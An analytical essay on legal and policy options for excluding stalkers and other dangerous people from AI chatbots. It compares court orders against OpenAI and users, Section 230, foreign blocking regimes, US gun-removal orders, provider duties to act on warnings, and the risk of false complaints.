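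The state's Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp by four votes to three. Three of the four justices relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users write. The fourth, Leondra Kruger, relied mainly on due process, reasoning that a court ordinarily cannot impose an order on a company that has not had its own chance to be heard. The dissenters thought the order merely required Yelp to help carry out a valid judgment against Bird.

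Doe's case is the reverse, because she sued the company but not the user. The man could not use Kruger's argument unchanged, since he was under no order and faced no punishment. But he arguably had more at stake than Yelp, because he lost access to a tool he had used for thousands of hours, while Yelp would have lost a few reviews out of millions. The evidence in both cases was also weaker because the person best placed to contest the accusations was absent when the judge acted.

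California's rules offer some ways to avoid this. A court should, where feasible, add a person to a lawsuit if the outcome could impair his interests, and it can appoint someone to act for him if he lacks the capacity. Doe could also have sought a civil harassment order against the man. A judge can grant a temporary order almost immediately, often without hearing the accused, but must normally hold a hearing within about three weeks at which he can respond. The victim then needs clear and convincing evidence to get a longer order. Such an order would have been about as quick as the one against OpenAI, and a judge could have used it to forbid the man from using AI tools to write about her. But it would have depended on him obeying it, and he believed that he was the victim of a conspiracy.

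### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot company?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For social networks and similar services, this can defeat demands like Doe's. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick and others complained repeatedly, and in 2017 a New York state judge issued an emergency order requiring Grindr to disable the profiles. A federal judge then refused to extend the order, and the federal courts eventually dismissed Herrick's claims, largely because of Section 230. They saw his lawsuit as an attempt to hold Grindr responsible for another user's content.

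A chatbot company has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230 because its own model produces the text. The statute protects a company only for information from another provider, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it was not meant to cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, though remarks in oral argument do not bind judges.

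Whether Section 230 protects OpenAI may depend on the message. When ChatGPT gave Doe an "integrity score" of 26%, it produced a number and a judgement that the man had not supplied, at least not in that form. OpenAI would have difficulty calling that someone else's information. When he asked ChatGPT to encode his sentence about her disappearance, the words were his own and ChatGPT did little more than convert them. Section 230 might well protect OpenAI from a claim based only on that message.

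It is less clear how the law would apply to the decision to restore his account. OpenAI could argue that choosing who may use its service is a publisher's decision, as in Herrick's case. Doe could answer that the danger came from what the model would write for the man, so OpenAI was responsible for its own product rather than for his posts. If the courts accept her answer, ignoring a credible complaint will be riskier for OpenAI than it has been for Grindr.

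### Orders against the user

A judge can avoid many of these problems by ordering the user himself not to use AI tools. In February 2024, an English court did this to Anthony Dover, a 48-year-old who had made more than 1,000 indecent images of children. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, the court told him not to "use, visit or access" AI creation tools without police permission. The ban covered text and image generators, and named the image model Stable Diffusion. It was part of a sexual harm prevention order, a civil order that English courts can make against sex offenders to protect the public. Breaking such an order is a crime.

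Dover's ban on AI tools lasts five years, the minimum for such an order. heise online's *UK* reports that he also had to pay £200, and that earlier restrictions on technology had mainly stopped offenders from using private browsing or deleting their browser history. Those restrictions helped the police see what an offender was doing, while Dover's ban forbids a whole type of software. News reports do not establish that he had used AI in his crimes. Prosecutors said they ask for such conditions when they see a continuing risk to children.

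Dover at least had a conviction and a court hearing of his own. The breadth of the order is harder to defend, particularly for text. Search engines, phones and word processors now include generative AI, so if the order is read literally, he could break it by looking up a train time. Police can give him permission, which makes the order less strict, but an officer must then decide which everyday software he may use.

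The police have to detect any breach, because the order doesn't require AI companies to look for the man it restricts. This is a serious weakness if he opens a chatbot account, but an advantage with Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run at home. No provider would notice him using it, but an officer who examined his computer might.

US courts can order much closer supervision of people on supervised release after a federal prison sentence. U.S. Courts' *Appendix*, a set of sample conditions for judges, includes wording that requires a person to declare every device and social media account. Probation officers can install monitoring software, search devices without warning, and limit the person to two computers or phones. The wording also covers smart refrigerators. A judge can list sites and applications that the person must not use, which could include ChatGPT. The person may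 have to pay for the monitoring.

Monitoring by a probation officer is probably the most effective way to exclude a person, since it covers the person's devices and not just one company's accounts. The person could still borrow a friend's laptop, but would risk returning to prison. Monitoring also takes away almost all of the person's privacy online. Courts have disagreed about how far *Packingham* limits internet restrictions on people under supervision. In *United States v. Rock* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld restrictions because the man was still serving his sentence. The following year, in *United States v. Holena*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected sweeping restrictions on another offender's use of computers and the internet, and told the trial judge to tailor them to the danger the offender posed.

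None of this was available against Doe's former partner, who had no conviction and so was not on supervised release. Victims often need help before a criminal court has decided anything.

### Kentucky's names instead of bans

States have less power over offenders who have completed their sentences, as *Packingham* showed. Kentucky has tried a condition on their social media use instead of a ban. A 2024 law requires registered sex offenders whose victims were children to display their full legal name on any social media account they control.

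A man who must stay on the register for life challenged the law anonymously. He had received a suspended sentence for child pornography offences committed when he was 18. He used X and Reddit under pseudonyms, and said that other users had threatened him and his family when he disclosed his conviction. A federal judge blocked enforcement of the law against him, but on January 26, 2026 the Sixth Circuit overturned that decision and sent the case back. It held that because he had challenged the whole law, the judge should have compared all its lawful and unlawful applications instead of focusing on his situation.

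The appeals court rejected the lower court's analysis of Kentucky's child predator law, as Hermes (2026) correctly reports in *The MLRC Digital Review*, a newsletter for media lawyers. It did not decide that the law was constitutional, so the headline of Latek (2026), *Kentucky child predator law upheld by appeals court*, overstates the result. Latek reports that Kentucky's attorney general announced the state could now enforce the law everywhere. No later decision appears to have been published, so the law's validity remains open.

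The appeals court distinguished the rule from North Carolina's ban because courts generally regard a duty to disclose as less restrictive than a prohibition. That suggests a judge might let a person keep one chatbot account under his verified name, with closer monitoring, instead of excluding him. But the man in Kentucky said he would leave social media altogether rather than put his name and family at risk, so for someone in his position the condition is in practice a ban.

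The ruling also offers stalking victims some encouragement. The judges suggested that the state's interest might be stronger in the case of a newly released abuser who uses social media to stalk past victims than in the case of this man, whose offences did not involve contacting children. A judge dealing with one user can examine that difference directly, which a legislature writing a rule for thousands of people cannot do. The Kentucky law probably does not apply to ordinary chatbots, since it covers platforms where users interact with one another and excludes search engines and email.

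### Orders against the provider in Brazil and Germany

Brazil shows how far a court can go in ordering companies to exclude named people. In July 2020, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered Facebook and Twitter to block accounts belonging to supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro, as part of an investigation into disinformation and threats against the court. The companies blocked the accounts inside Brazil, but some users got around the block by changing their location settings, so Moraes demanded a worldwide one. Facebook resisted until he fined it and a local employee faced possible criminal liability.

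The conflict grew in 2024, when X (formerly Twitter) refused to block more accounts and closed its Brazilian office. Moraes shut off the entire site in Brazil from the end of August until October, by which time X had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. More than 20 million people lost the service over a dispute about a small number of users. A similar penalty against a major AI company would interrupt the work of many people unconnected to the banned person.

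X also complained that Moraes issued orders in secret and without explanation. The court replied that all its decisions contained reasons and that the people affected could see them. Either way, a company that receives only a short instruction to close an account cannot judge whether the court was right. Moraes has also issued orders directly to individuals. In July 2025 he barred Bolsonaro, who was on trial over an alleged coup plot, from social media. The next month he put Bolsonaro under house arrest after Bolsonaro's messages appeared on allies' accounts. Blocking Bolsonaro's own profiles would not have kept those messages off the other accounts.

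Germany is considering a more careful procedure for victims of online abuse. The justice ministry published a draft law in April 2026, and the cabinet approved a revised version on October 7. The revised version still provides for blocking and now also covers group chats in messaging services, according to *Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt* (2026), a statement by the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute. Köver (2026) reports in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* that the cabinet also added a right to have platforms delete unlawful content. The bill had not become law by November 11, when Dobler (2026) reported in *Digitale Gewalt* that the government expected it to cause 3,810 extra court proceedings a year.

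*Synopse* (2026), a side-by-side comparison with existing law, reproduces the April text, though the cabinet may have changed parts of it. Under that text, a victim can ask a regional court to make a social network block all the accounts it knows a user has, for a reasonable period. She must show that he committed a listed offence, such as stalking or threats, and seriously violated her personal rights. The block must also be necessary to prevent further offences. The court should normally find it necessary if he refuses to sign a promise to stop, backed by a financial penalty, or breaks one he has signed. It must also consider milder measures.

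A blocked user could no longer post, comment or share, but should still be able to read. The network would have to stop him from opening new accounts where this was technically and economically reasonable. It could leave alone any account he had not used for the abuse, unless he seemed likely to use it that way. These limits come much closer to what *Packingham* requires than a complete ban does. The djb, Germany's association of women lawyers, wants the law to cover more kinds of abuse, but agrees that the threshold for blocking an account should be high because blocking interferes so deeply with free expression.

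The draft also requires the court to include the user in the case if it knows who he is. If it does not, the network has to send him the accusations, screenshots of the disputed posts and a deadline for replying, and let him answer anonymously. This would work equally well for a chatbot company, which can contact an account holder even when the court cannot. But the process is slow, because a block takes effect only once the decision is final, after any appeal, and the draft has no emergency procedure of its own. Doe, who applied for an emergency order two days after a judge ordered her stalker's release, could not have waited that long.

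The German draft would not have removed the man in Doe's case from ChatGPT, because it allows account blocks only on social networks. It defines these as platforms where users communicate, mainly or as an essential function, by sharing content with one another. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot does not fit that definition. The man made his reports in a private chat and sent them to Doe's relatives and clients himself, so a German court using this procedure would have had no social media account to block. X, whose users can also talk to the chatbot Grok, probably does fit the definition, but a court would be blocking a user's ability to post, and the user might still be able to ask Grok questions in private.

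## What do gun prohibitions show about exclusion by court order?

US courts have far more experience barring dangerous people from guns than from chatbots. The German draft would make a victim wait for a final decision, while the order against OpenAI took effect before the court had heard the user. US gun law handles this conflict between speed and fairness in two ways. A federal statute bans a person from having guns only after a hearing. State extreme risk laws let a judge impose a ban within hours, but it lapses within weeks unless a judge confirms it at a full hearing.

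### A ban that follows a hearing

Section 922(g)(8) of the federal criminal code makes it a felony to possess a gun while under certain domestic violence orders. The ban applies automatically, even if the judge who made the order never mentioned guns.

George Mason University's *18 U.S.C. § 922(g)(8)* lists the conditions a court order must meet to bar someone from having a gun. The person must have had actual notice of a hearing and a chance to take part in it. The order must forbid him to harass, stalk or threaten an intimate partner or a child of either of them, or to do anything else that would make the partner reasonably fear injury. It must also either include a finding that he is a credible threat to their physical safety or explicitly forbid him to use force against them. An intimate partner is a spouse, a former spouse, the other parent of his child, or someone who has lived with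 him, so an order protecting a girlfriend who has never lived with him counts only if they have a child together.

An emergency order that a judge makes without notice or a hearing does not trigger the federal gun ban, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *United States v. Edward Gyn Hamm* (CounselStack). But this protection is limited. Another appeals court held, in a decision available from Arizona Courts, that a defendant cannot escape conviction by showing that the state proceedings were unconstitutional in some other way, provided he had an adequate chance to have a court review them. The ban lasts as long as the order does. Charles Kinkaid could not get a concealed pistol licence because he was under a permanent order from 1996, according to a ruling on FindLaw.

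### What *Rahimi* settled

In December 2019 Zackey Rahimi argued with his girlfriend in a car park, dragged her back to his car, and fired a gun as she escaped. A Texas court found that he was a credible threat to her and issued a restraining order, which he did not contest. Police later suspected him of a series of shootings, searched his home, and found a pistol and a rifle.

Rahimi argued that every application of § 922(g)(8), not just the one to him, violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. A federal appeals court agreed in 2023, applying the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Bruen*, which requires modern gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

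The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts accepted similar early laws instead of requiring an exact historical match. Some of these laws made people post a bond if others feared them, and some punished people for menacing others with weapons. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, dissented. He argued that the majority had failed to follow his instructions on how to analyse gun laws, the ABA Journal reported.

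According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Rahimi*, the Supreme Court held only that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's physical safety. The majority did not decide whether the ban is constitutional when a judge forbade violence without making that finding. It also rejected the government's broader argument that Congress may disarm people simply because they are not "responsible".

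A later prosecution in Texas shows why the missing finding matters. Perez-Gallan carried a gun while transporting valuable cargo, although a court document prohibited it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2026), the document was a checkbox form with no express finding that he was a credible threat. Prosecutors also had a family court restraining order, but it could not support the charge because they admitted they had no proof that he knew about the hearing.

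Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024) note in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* that the justices in *Rahimi* did not explicitly address extreme risk laws, decisions made before a hearing, or possible due process objections. Swanson and colleagues still think the reasoning favours civil orders based on an individual finding of danger. That seems right once the person has had a hearing, but the reasoning gives much less support to emergency orders in the weeks before one.

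### How California's extreme risk order works

An extreme risk protection order temporarily removes guns from a person a judge considers dangerous. The person need not have a conviction or a psychiatric diagnosis, and the threat need not involve a partner. *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, published by the gun control group Everytown, counts 22 states with such laws, most recently Maine.

California passed its gun violence restraining order law in 2014, after a man killed six people in Isla Vista. Sheriff's deputies had visited him a few weeks earlier because his family was worried, but found no grounds to detain him. The order has three forms.

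| Order | Who may ask | What the judge must find | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary emergency order | A police officer, even when the courts are closed | Reasonable cause to believe that the danger is immediate and present | Up to 21 days |
| Ex parte order | Police, relatives and others on the legal list | A substantial likelihood of significant danger in the near future | Up to 21 days |
| Order after a hearing | The same people | Clear and convincing evidence of significant danger | One to five years |

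For all of these, the judge must also find that milder measures have failed or would be inadequate.

According to WomensLaw's guide for victims of abuse, *What is a gun violence restraining order?*, those who can apply for an order include the police, immediate relatives, dating partners, roommates, employers, and staff at the person's school or college. A coworker needs the employer's approval and at least a year of regular contact with the person. Since January 2026, prosecutors in some counties have also been able to apply. Anyone else who wants an order has to persuade one of these people to apply.

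The applicant for an ex parte order describes the danger in a sworn statement, and the judge must rule that day or on the next court day. The judge has to consider any threat or act of violence in the past six months, including threats by text message, email or social media. If the judge grants the order, a police officer or another adult not involved in the case must hand it to the person it names, if they can reasonably find him.

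The court must then hold a hearing within 21 days. The applicant has to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", and if she fails, the judge must cancel the temporary order. Massachusetts and Washington require only the lower standard (Rochford and Ashok, 2026, *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*). A Californian who does not want to contest the order can file a form giving up his gun rights, and the court then issues the order without a hearing.

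The hearing is less equal in practice than in law. Colorado provides the accused person with a lawyer, but California does not. *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order among respondents* (Pear, Schleimer and colleagues, 2026) examined court files on 679 Californians who received orders between 2016 and 2019. The side seeking the order had a lawyer at 75.5% of the hearings, and the accused person had one at 15.9%.

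A judge who grants the longer order sets its length by estimating how long the danger will last. During the order's final three months, anyone who could have applied for the original order can ask for a renewal of one to five years. The person under the order can ask the court once a year to end it early, and the judge must end it if the evidence of danger is no longer clear and convincing. Breaking the order is a misdemeanour (a less serious crime) and brings a further five-year gun ban. Knowingly filing a false petition, or filing one to harass someone, is also a misdemeanour.

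### How often judges agree

*Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Maryland and Washington. Only Colorado, Florida and Maryland provided data on both granted and refused emergency petitions. Judges in those three states granted 88.7% of emergency petitions overall, and more than 98% in Florida.

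The approval rate was lower once the gun owner could respond. Across all six states, 77.5% of final hearings ended in an order, including orders the owner agreed to. Another 7.2% ended in denial and 9.3% in dismissal. Connecticut had the lowest rate of orders, 50.9%, but judges there were less sceptical than that figure suggests, because many cases closed in another way, for example when the owner transferred his guns to somebody else or let the authorities destroy them.

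A high approval rate may mean that judges approve almost anything, or that the police bring only strong cases. Police filed about 90% of the petitions, and an officer has usually met the person and written a report before going to court.

*Colorado's first year of extreme risk protection orders* (Barnard, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) found that judges granted 85% of police petitions but only 15% of those from family or household members. Of the 109 petitions filed that year, four were obvious misuses of the law and none of those led to an order, so most of the failed family petitions were not obvious misuses. The relatives may have had too little evidence, or they may have had enough but not known how to present it.

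### Whether the orders prevent harm

The best-known estimates concern suicide. Swanson and colleagues matched 4,583 people under orders in four states with death records and found that 45 had died by suicide, 20 of them with guns. To estimate how many would have died without the orders, they first used published fatality rates to estimate the number of attempts. About 90% of people who shoot themselves die, compared with 2% of those who take an overdose, so there are roughly 50 overdose attempts for each overdose death. From the 25 deaths by means other than guns, they estimated that there had been 794 attempts by those means.

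The team then assumed that 39% of those attempts would have involved a gun without an order. That would have meant about 315 deaths instead of 45, or one suicide averted for every 17 orders. When they assumed 28%, the estimate was one for every 23.

The study had no comparison group, so these numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, one more overdose death in the data would have raised the estimate of lives saved by about 17. The team also could not calculate a margin of error. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed* that one suicide was averted for every 22 orders, but they used similar reasoning, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

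A newer study, *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), tracked whole county populations in four states that had passed extreme risk laws and eight that had not. It found 3.79 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people in the first year after the laws passed, or 675 lives saved by its calculation. This estimate is too large to believe, because the average gun suicide rate in the four states was only 2.1 per 100,000 and would have had to be nearly three times as high without the laws. The estimates for later years were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

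Doe needed protection from someone else's violence, and the evidence that gun prohibitions provide it is weaker. In *Extreme risk protection orders in response to threats of multiple victim/mass shooting*, Zeoli, Frattaroli and colleagues (2022) examined 6,787 cases from the same six states. Of these, 662 involved a threat to kill at least three people, most often at a school. Judges granted 93% of these petitions at the emergency stage and 84% of those that reached a final hearing. The study shows that people use the law when someone threatens a massacre. It cannot show how many massacres the orders prevented, because most people who make such threats never carry them out, and Zeoli and colleagues do not claim that it does.

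Rochford and Ashok tried to measure the laws' effect on shootings in ten states, comparing each with a weighted mix of states without such a law. Gun violence fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island relative to their comparisons, mainly because there were fewer non-fatal assaults. They found no change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington, and the comparison failed for the other four states, including California. The two reductions were so large that the researchers suspected other causes had contributed.

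In Californian court files, Pear, Schleimer and colleagues found that arrests fell to less than half their previous rate while people were under an order, and arrests for gun violence fell to a fifth. But police seek these orders when someone's behaviour is at its worst, and many people would have calmed down anyway. Police also arrested some of them or took them for psychiatric detention at the time of the order, and people in custody have fewer chances to be arrested again. The drop was about the same whether or not the file recorded that anyone had removed guns, which suggests that much of it had little to do with the guns. Earlier studies found that the share of people arrested rose after the orders in Washington and Indiana and stayed the same in Connecticut.

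Because guns are much deadlier than the usual alternatives, the orders very probably prevent some suicides, although nobody knows how many. Whether they protect other people is still uncertain.

### Background checks and private sales

An order has to remove the guns a person owns and stop him from buying more. Anyone who buys from a licensed dealer must show identification and complete Form 4473, a federal form whose instructions repeat the ban in § 922(g)(8). The dealer then submits the buyer's details for a check against government databases. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders in California*, by Giffords, another gun control group, explains that a person under a California order will fail this check. Every dealer relies on the same system, so a buyer who fails at one shop cannot get around the check by going to another.

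Court-ordered gun prohibitions seem to work well at preventing legal purchases. Half of the Californians studied by Pear, Schleimer and colleagues had legally acquired a gun before their order, but none bought or tried to buy one legally while an order was in force. They may have known that the background check would stop them.

The checks do not cover every sale, because federal law does not require a private individual who sells an occasional gun to check the buyer. California closes most of this gap by requiring private sales to go through dealers, but many states do not, and illegal sellers skip the checks everywhere. Swanson and colleagues attribute some of the orders' failures to such sales. Eight of the 20 gun suicides in their study happened while an order was in force, though the researchers could not tell how those people had obtained their guns. Open-weight models, which anyone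 can download and run without a provider, leave a similar gap in a chatbot ban.

Removing the guns a person already has is also difficult. In the Californian files, the person had guns at the time of the crisis in 76% of cases, but removal under the order was recorded in only 50%. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the difference, but some owners had probably hidden a gun or given it to a friend.

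### Guns and chatbots compared

If police miss a gun, its owner can still use it years later, but ChatGPT works only through OpenAI's servers, so closing a person's account immediately ends all use of that account. This makes a ban easier to enforce in one respect, because there is no object to find and seize. However, the person can open another account in minutes, usually for free, whereas a gun costs money and a dealer will ask who the buyer is.

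Most people can live without a gun more easily than they can work without a computer, but the experiences of people who need a gun for work show how a chatbot ban might affect someone's livelihood. Pear, Knoepke and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders*, interviewed 24 Californians who had been under gun orders. Some barely noticed the ban, but a police officer said it had ended her career, and an armoured truck driver kept his job only because his employer found him other work. A ban from a major AI provider could be just as serious for a programmer or translator whose employer expects them to use AI. Interviews with a small group of volunteers cannot show how common such losses are, but a judge would need to ask about them.

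An order can also harm someone after it ends. One woman interviewed said that a judge had thrown out the temporary order against her, but it still appeared in background checks, and landlords and an employer had turned her away because of it. California does not automatically seal these records. Closing an AI account does the user less lasting damage, at least as long as the provider tells nobody else.

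The strongest evidence for gun orders concerns suicide, and it applies poorly to chatbot bans. Removing a gun can save a suicidal person's life even if he makes another attempt, because the other method will probably be less lethal. A stalker without a chatbot can still write to his victim's family, telephone her, or wait outside her home. He may write fewer letters, and they may look less authoritative, which was roughly what Doe said about the reports. That would help a victim, but much less than replacing a gunshot with an overdose helps a suicidal person, and nobody has measured the effect.

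In *Rahimi*, Roberts relied on a long American tradition of disarming people who threatened others. There is no similar tradition of taking away someone's pen or printing press because he threatened his neighbour, so the decision does not show that a judge who can suspend a right named in the Constitution can more easily suspend access to a chatbot. It is more useful as a guide to what a court should establish, namely that this particular person is a credible threat to someone's physical safety and that the restriction is temporary.

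California's procedure for gun orders is easier to adopt. The emergency order against OpenAI lasted 23 days, close to the state's 21-day limit for a temporary gun order. But a gun owner would have been the named party in the case and would have received the papers and notice of when he could respond.

Before issuing a gun order, a California judge must also find that the person is dangerous because he has or could get a gun, and that no milder measure would be enough. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a finding that access to it makes the person more dangerous, not merely that he is dangerous and uses one. Doe's lawyers had some evidence for this in the dozens of reports the man had made with ChatGPT. But he didn't need ChatGPT to leave the voicemail about her legs, which was the clearest threat of violence.

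## Should a provider act on a victim's or family's word alone?

A Californian who wants a relative's guns removed has to convince a judge, even in an emergency. A victim or relative who writes to an AI company is asking it to decide without a judge, and usually without hearing from the user. Colorado judges granted few of the petitions that relatives filed in the first year of the state's gun-removal law, so a provider that accepted every request would probably ban many people whom a court would not restrict.

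### Where a non-user can complain

No main provider appears to have a form for requesting a ban on a named person. The April 2026 account of OpenAI's enforcement does not mention reports from people outside the service, and Doe contacted the company by email.

Anyone can ask OpenAI to remove personal information about them from ChatGPT's answers, and Google accepts legal complaints about what its chatbot Gemini produces. Anthropic's reporting page is similarly limited. These channels suit complaints about a particular piece of text. They are less suited to a stalking victim who may have the text but wants to report the man who keeps sending it.

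A victim can also go to the police, who can contact the provider. An officer's request is more likely to reach someone who handles threats, but the victim first has to persuade the officer to make it.

### The case for acting

Going to court is slow for most victims, even if the hearing is quick, whereas a provider could act in an afternoon. Doe got her order four days after applying for it, but that was five months after she wrote to OpenAI, and she had a law firm that specialises in suing technology companies. A victim without such a firm would have to find a lawyer, pay for the work and explain to a judge how a chatbot was involved in the stalking.

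Victims and relatives know things that the provider cannot detect, such as whether the recipient of a polite letter has changed her phone number twice to get away from its sender.

A ban costs the provider little. In Doe's case, even a subscriber to the most expensive version of ChatGPT was worth about $200 a month. Reviewing complaints properly costs more. If one user in 100,000 became the subject of a complaint each year, a service with a billion users would receive 10,000 complaints, many with long attachments. A company of OpenAI's size could manage that number, but it would be tempted to save money by banning everyone who is accused or by ignoring all the complaints.

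Most of the harm from a mistaken ban falls on the user. The small harm to the provider is therefore a better argument for a suspension of a few days, which the provider can reverse, than for a permanent ban.

### Does a warning create a legal duty?

US law does not generally require a person or company to protect a stranger from somebody else. The main exceptions apply when the defendant helped create the danger, or had a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

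The best-known special-relationship case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger. The state legislature later limited the duty to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

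OpenAI denies having a comparable duty. It is defending lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shootings of February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. The plaintiffs include victims, relatives and the Province of British Columbia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In a motion made public on December 7, OpenAI argued that it was not like a psychotherapist whose patient "makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person".

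The comparison with therapists is weak in some respects. A therapist has training, meets the patient and treats a few dozen people, while OpenAI's reviewers see fragments of conversations with people they will never meet. But unlike a therapist, OpenAI has a verbatim record of everything the user typed, and it already employs people to look for threats.

A victim who has warned the company may not need the comparison. She can argue that the company helped create the danger by supplying the tool that produced the harassing documents. Her warning would then make the harm foreseeable, identify the likely victim, and set a date after which the company could not claim ignorance. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's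 Crimes*. That defence would be much harder to use against Doe.

The company's reply to a warning may also affect its liability. US courts sometimes hold a defendant liable for carelessly doing something it had undertaken to do, if somebody relied on it. A victim who delayed going to court because a company had told her it was reviewing her report would have some basis for such a claim. Doe received that assurance, though it is unclear whether she delayed anything because of it.

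She would still have to prove causation, meaning that a ban would have prevented her injury. A law journal post, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), predicts that negligence cases will depend largely on causation and on their particular facts. The Tumbler Ridge attack shows why causation is hard to prove, because closing Van Rootselaar's account evidently did not end her use of ChatGPT or prevent the attack. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, yet its own motion describes her using ChatGPT that autumn, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

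The plaintiffs therefore focus on the decision not to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

No US court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether a chatbot provider has a duty to protect someone after a warning about a user. The rulings so far concern other questions. In April a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, to wait for a similar case in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence, which the widow of a man killed there disputes, according to Law360's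 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Given this uncertainty, a company's lawyers might advise it to ban anyone a victim complains about, since a banned user rarely has a good legal claim against the company and an injured victim might. Or they might advise it not to open a reporting channel, so that it never receives warnings it could be liable for ignoring. Either policy would protect the company more than the public. A court could discourage both by requiring only a reasonable review of each credible warning, so that a company that investigated and honestly found nothing would not be liable.

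### False and mistaken reports

US copyright law makes it riskier for a website to ignore a complaint than to accept it. Under a 1998 law, a website that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice is protected from damages over what its users posted. Websites therefore have good reason to remove material before checking whether the complaint is justified.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent by automated systems to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material complained about plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. In 28.4%, something about the request raised doubts about its validity. They also found that about 70% of requests to Google Image Search, which came more often from individuals and small businesses,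 were questionable. One prolific sender sent many of those, but without that sender the figure was still over a third.

Many of these senders were careless or wrong about the law, and did not intend to deceive anyone. False claims of ownership are closer to lying, and YouTube judged that more than 8% of the videos reported through its public copyright form in the first half of 2021 were probably the subject of such claims. The rate was far lower for the tools it reserves for selected rights holders, which suggests that a form open to everyone will attract more abuse than one limited to, for example, the police and victim support organisations. But a limited form would exclude victims who don't have the support of such an organisation.

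The closest evidence on stalking is older and comes from a much smaller sample. Sheridan and Blaauw (2004), in *Characteristics of False Stalking Reports*, studied 357 reports of stalking, set aside the uncertain ones, and judged 11.5% of the rest to be false. About 70% of the false reports appeared to come from people with delusions. A provider that looks only for lies would miss these reports, because the people making them believe they are being stalked. Some people may now be developing the same belief in long conversations with a chatbot.

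If that rate applied to reports made to AI companies, a provider that banned everyone accused of stalking would be wrong about one time in nine. The real rate could be higher, because filling in an online form takes less effort than talking to the police or a researcher. It could also be lower, because someone who only wants attention gains little from a form. No provider appears to publish figures on false reports about its users.

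Organised groups can also file false complaints. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of them, some through duplicate accounts, to get activists and other critics of the government removed from the platform. A provider should therefore give little weight to the number of complaints about one person, and treat a single complaint with a police reference number as better evidence than hundreds that use the same phrases.

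An abusive partner could make a convincing false complaint against his victim without anyone's help. He knows her email address, her medical history and perhaps her passwords, and he can submit a real photograph of a bruise with a false account of who caused it. He can also use an AI model to fabricate threatening messages from her. She may be using a chatbot to plan how to leave him, compare shelters or draft her own application for a protective order, in which case a ban would take away that help when she especially needs it. The provider would have no easy way to tell his false complaint from a real victim's.

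### Checking the story

A provider's one real advantage over a judge at an emergency hearing is that it can compare the complaint with the user's chats. However, it cannot interview neighbours or find out who sent a voicemail.

Checking a complaint by reading the named person's chats invades their privacy. A stranger's complaint could lead an employee to read those chats even though nothing in them had been flagged. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and plans to resign. If anyone could prompt a search by filling in a form, a jealous husband could have his wife's chats read every month.

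A provider can intrude much less if the requester supplies something specific to search for. In Doe's case, OpenAI could have searched the man's account for her name and for passages from the reports she held, without opening his conversations about anything else.

A requester has a weaker case without specific details that the provider can match against its records. "He is dangerous and he uses ChatGPT" might be true, but a provider that accepted this as sufficient grounds could justify reading years of his conversations to look for evidence.

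The provider also has to be careful about its reply. US law on stored electronic communications restricts what it can disclose of a user's messages to outsiders, but leaves it much freer to look at them itself. Even confirming that an account exists could help an abuser who is using the form to find out whether his former partner has a new email address. The safest course is to send every requester the same acknowledgement, whatever the search finds. This will frustrate real victims, who want to know whether anything has happened, but that seems hard to avoid unless a court or the police become involved.

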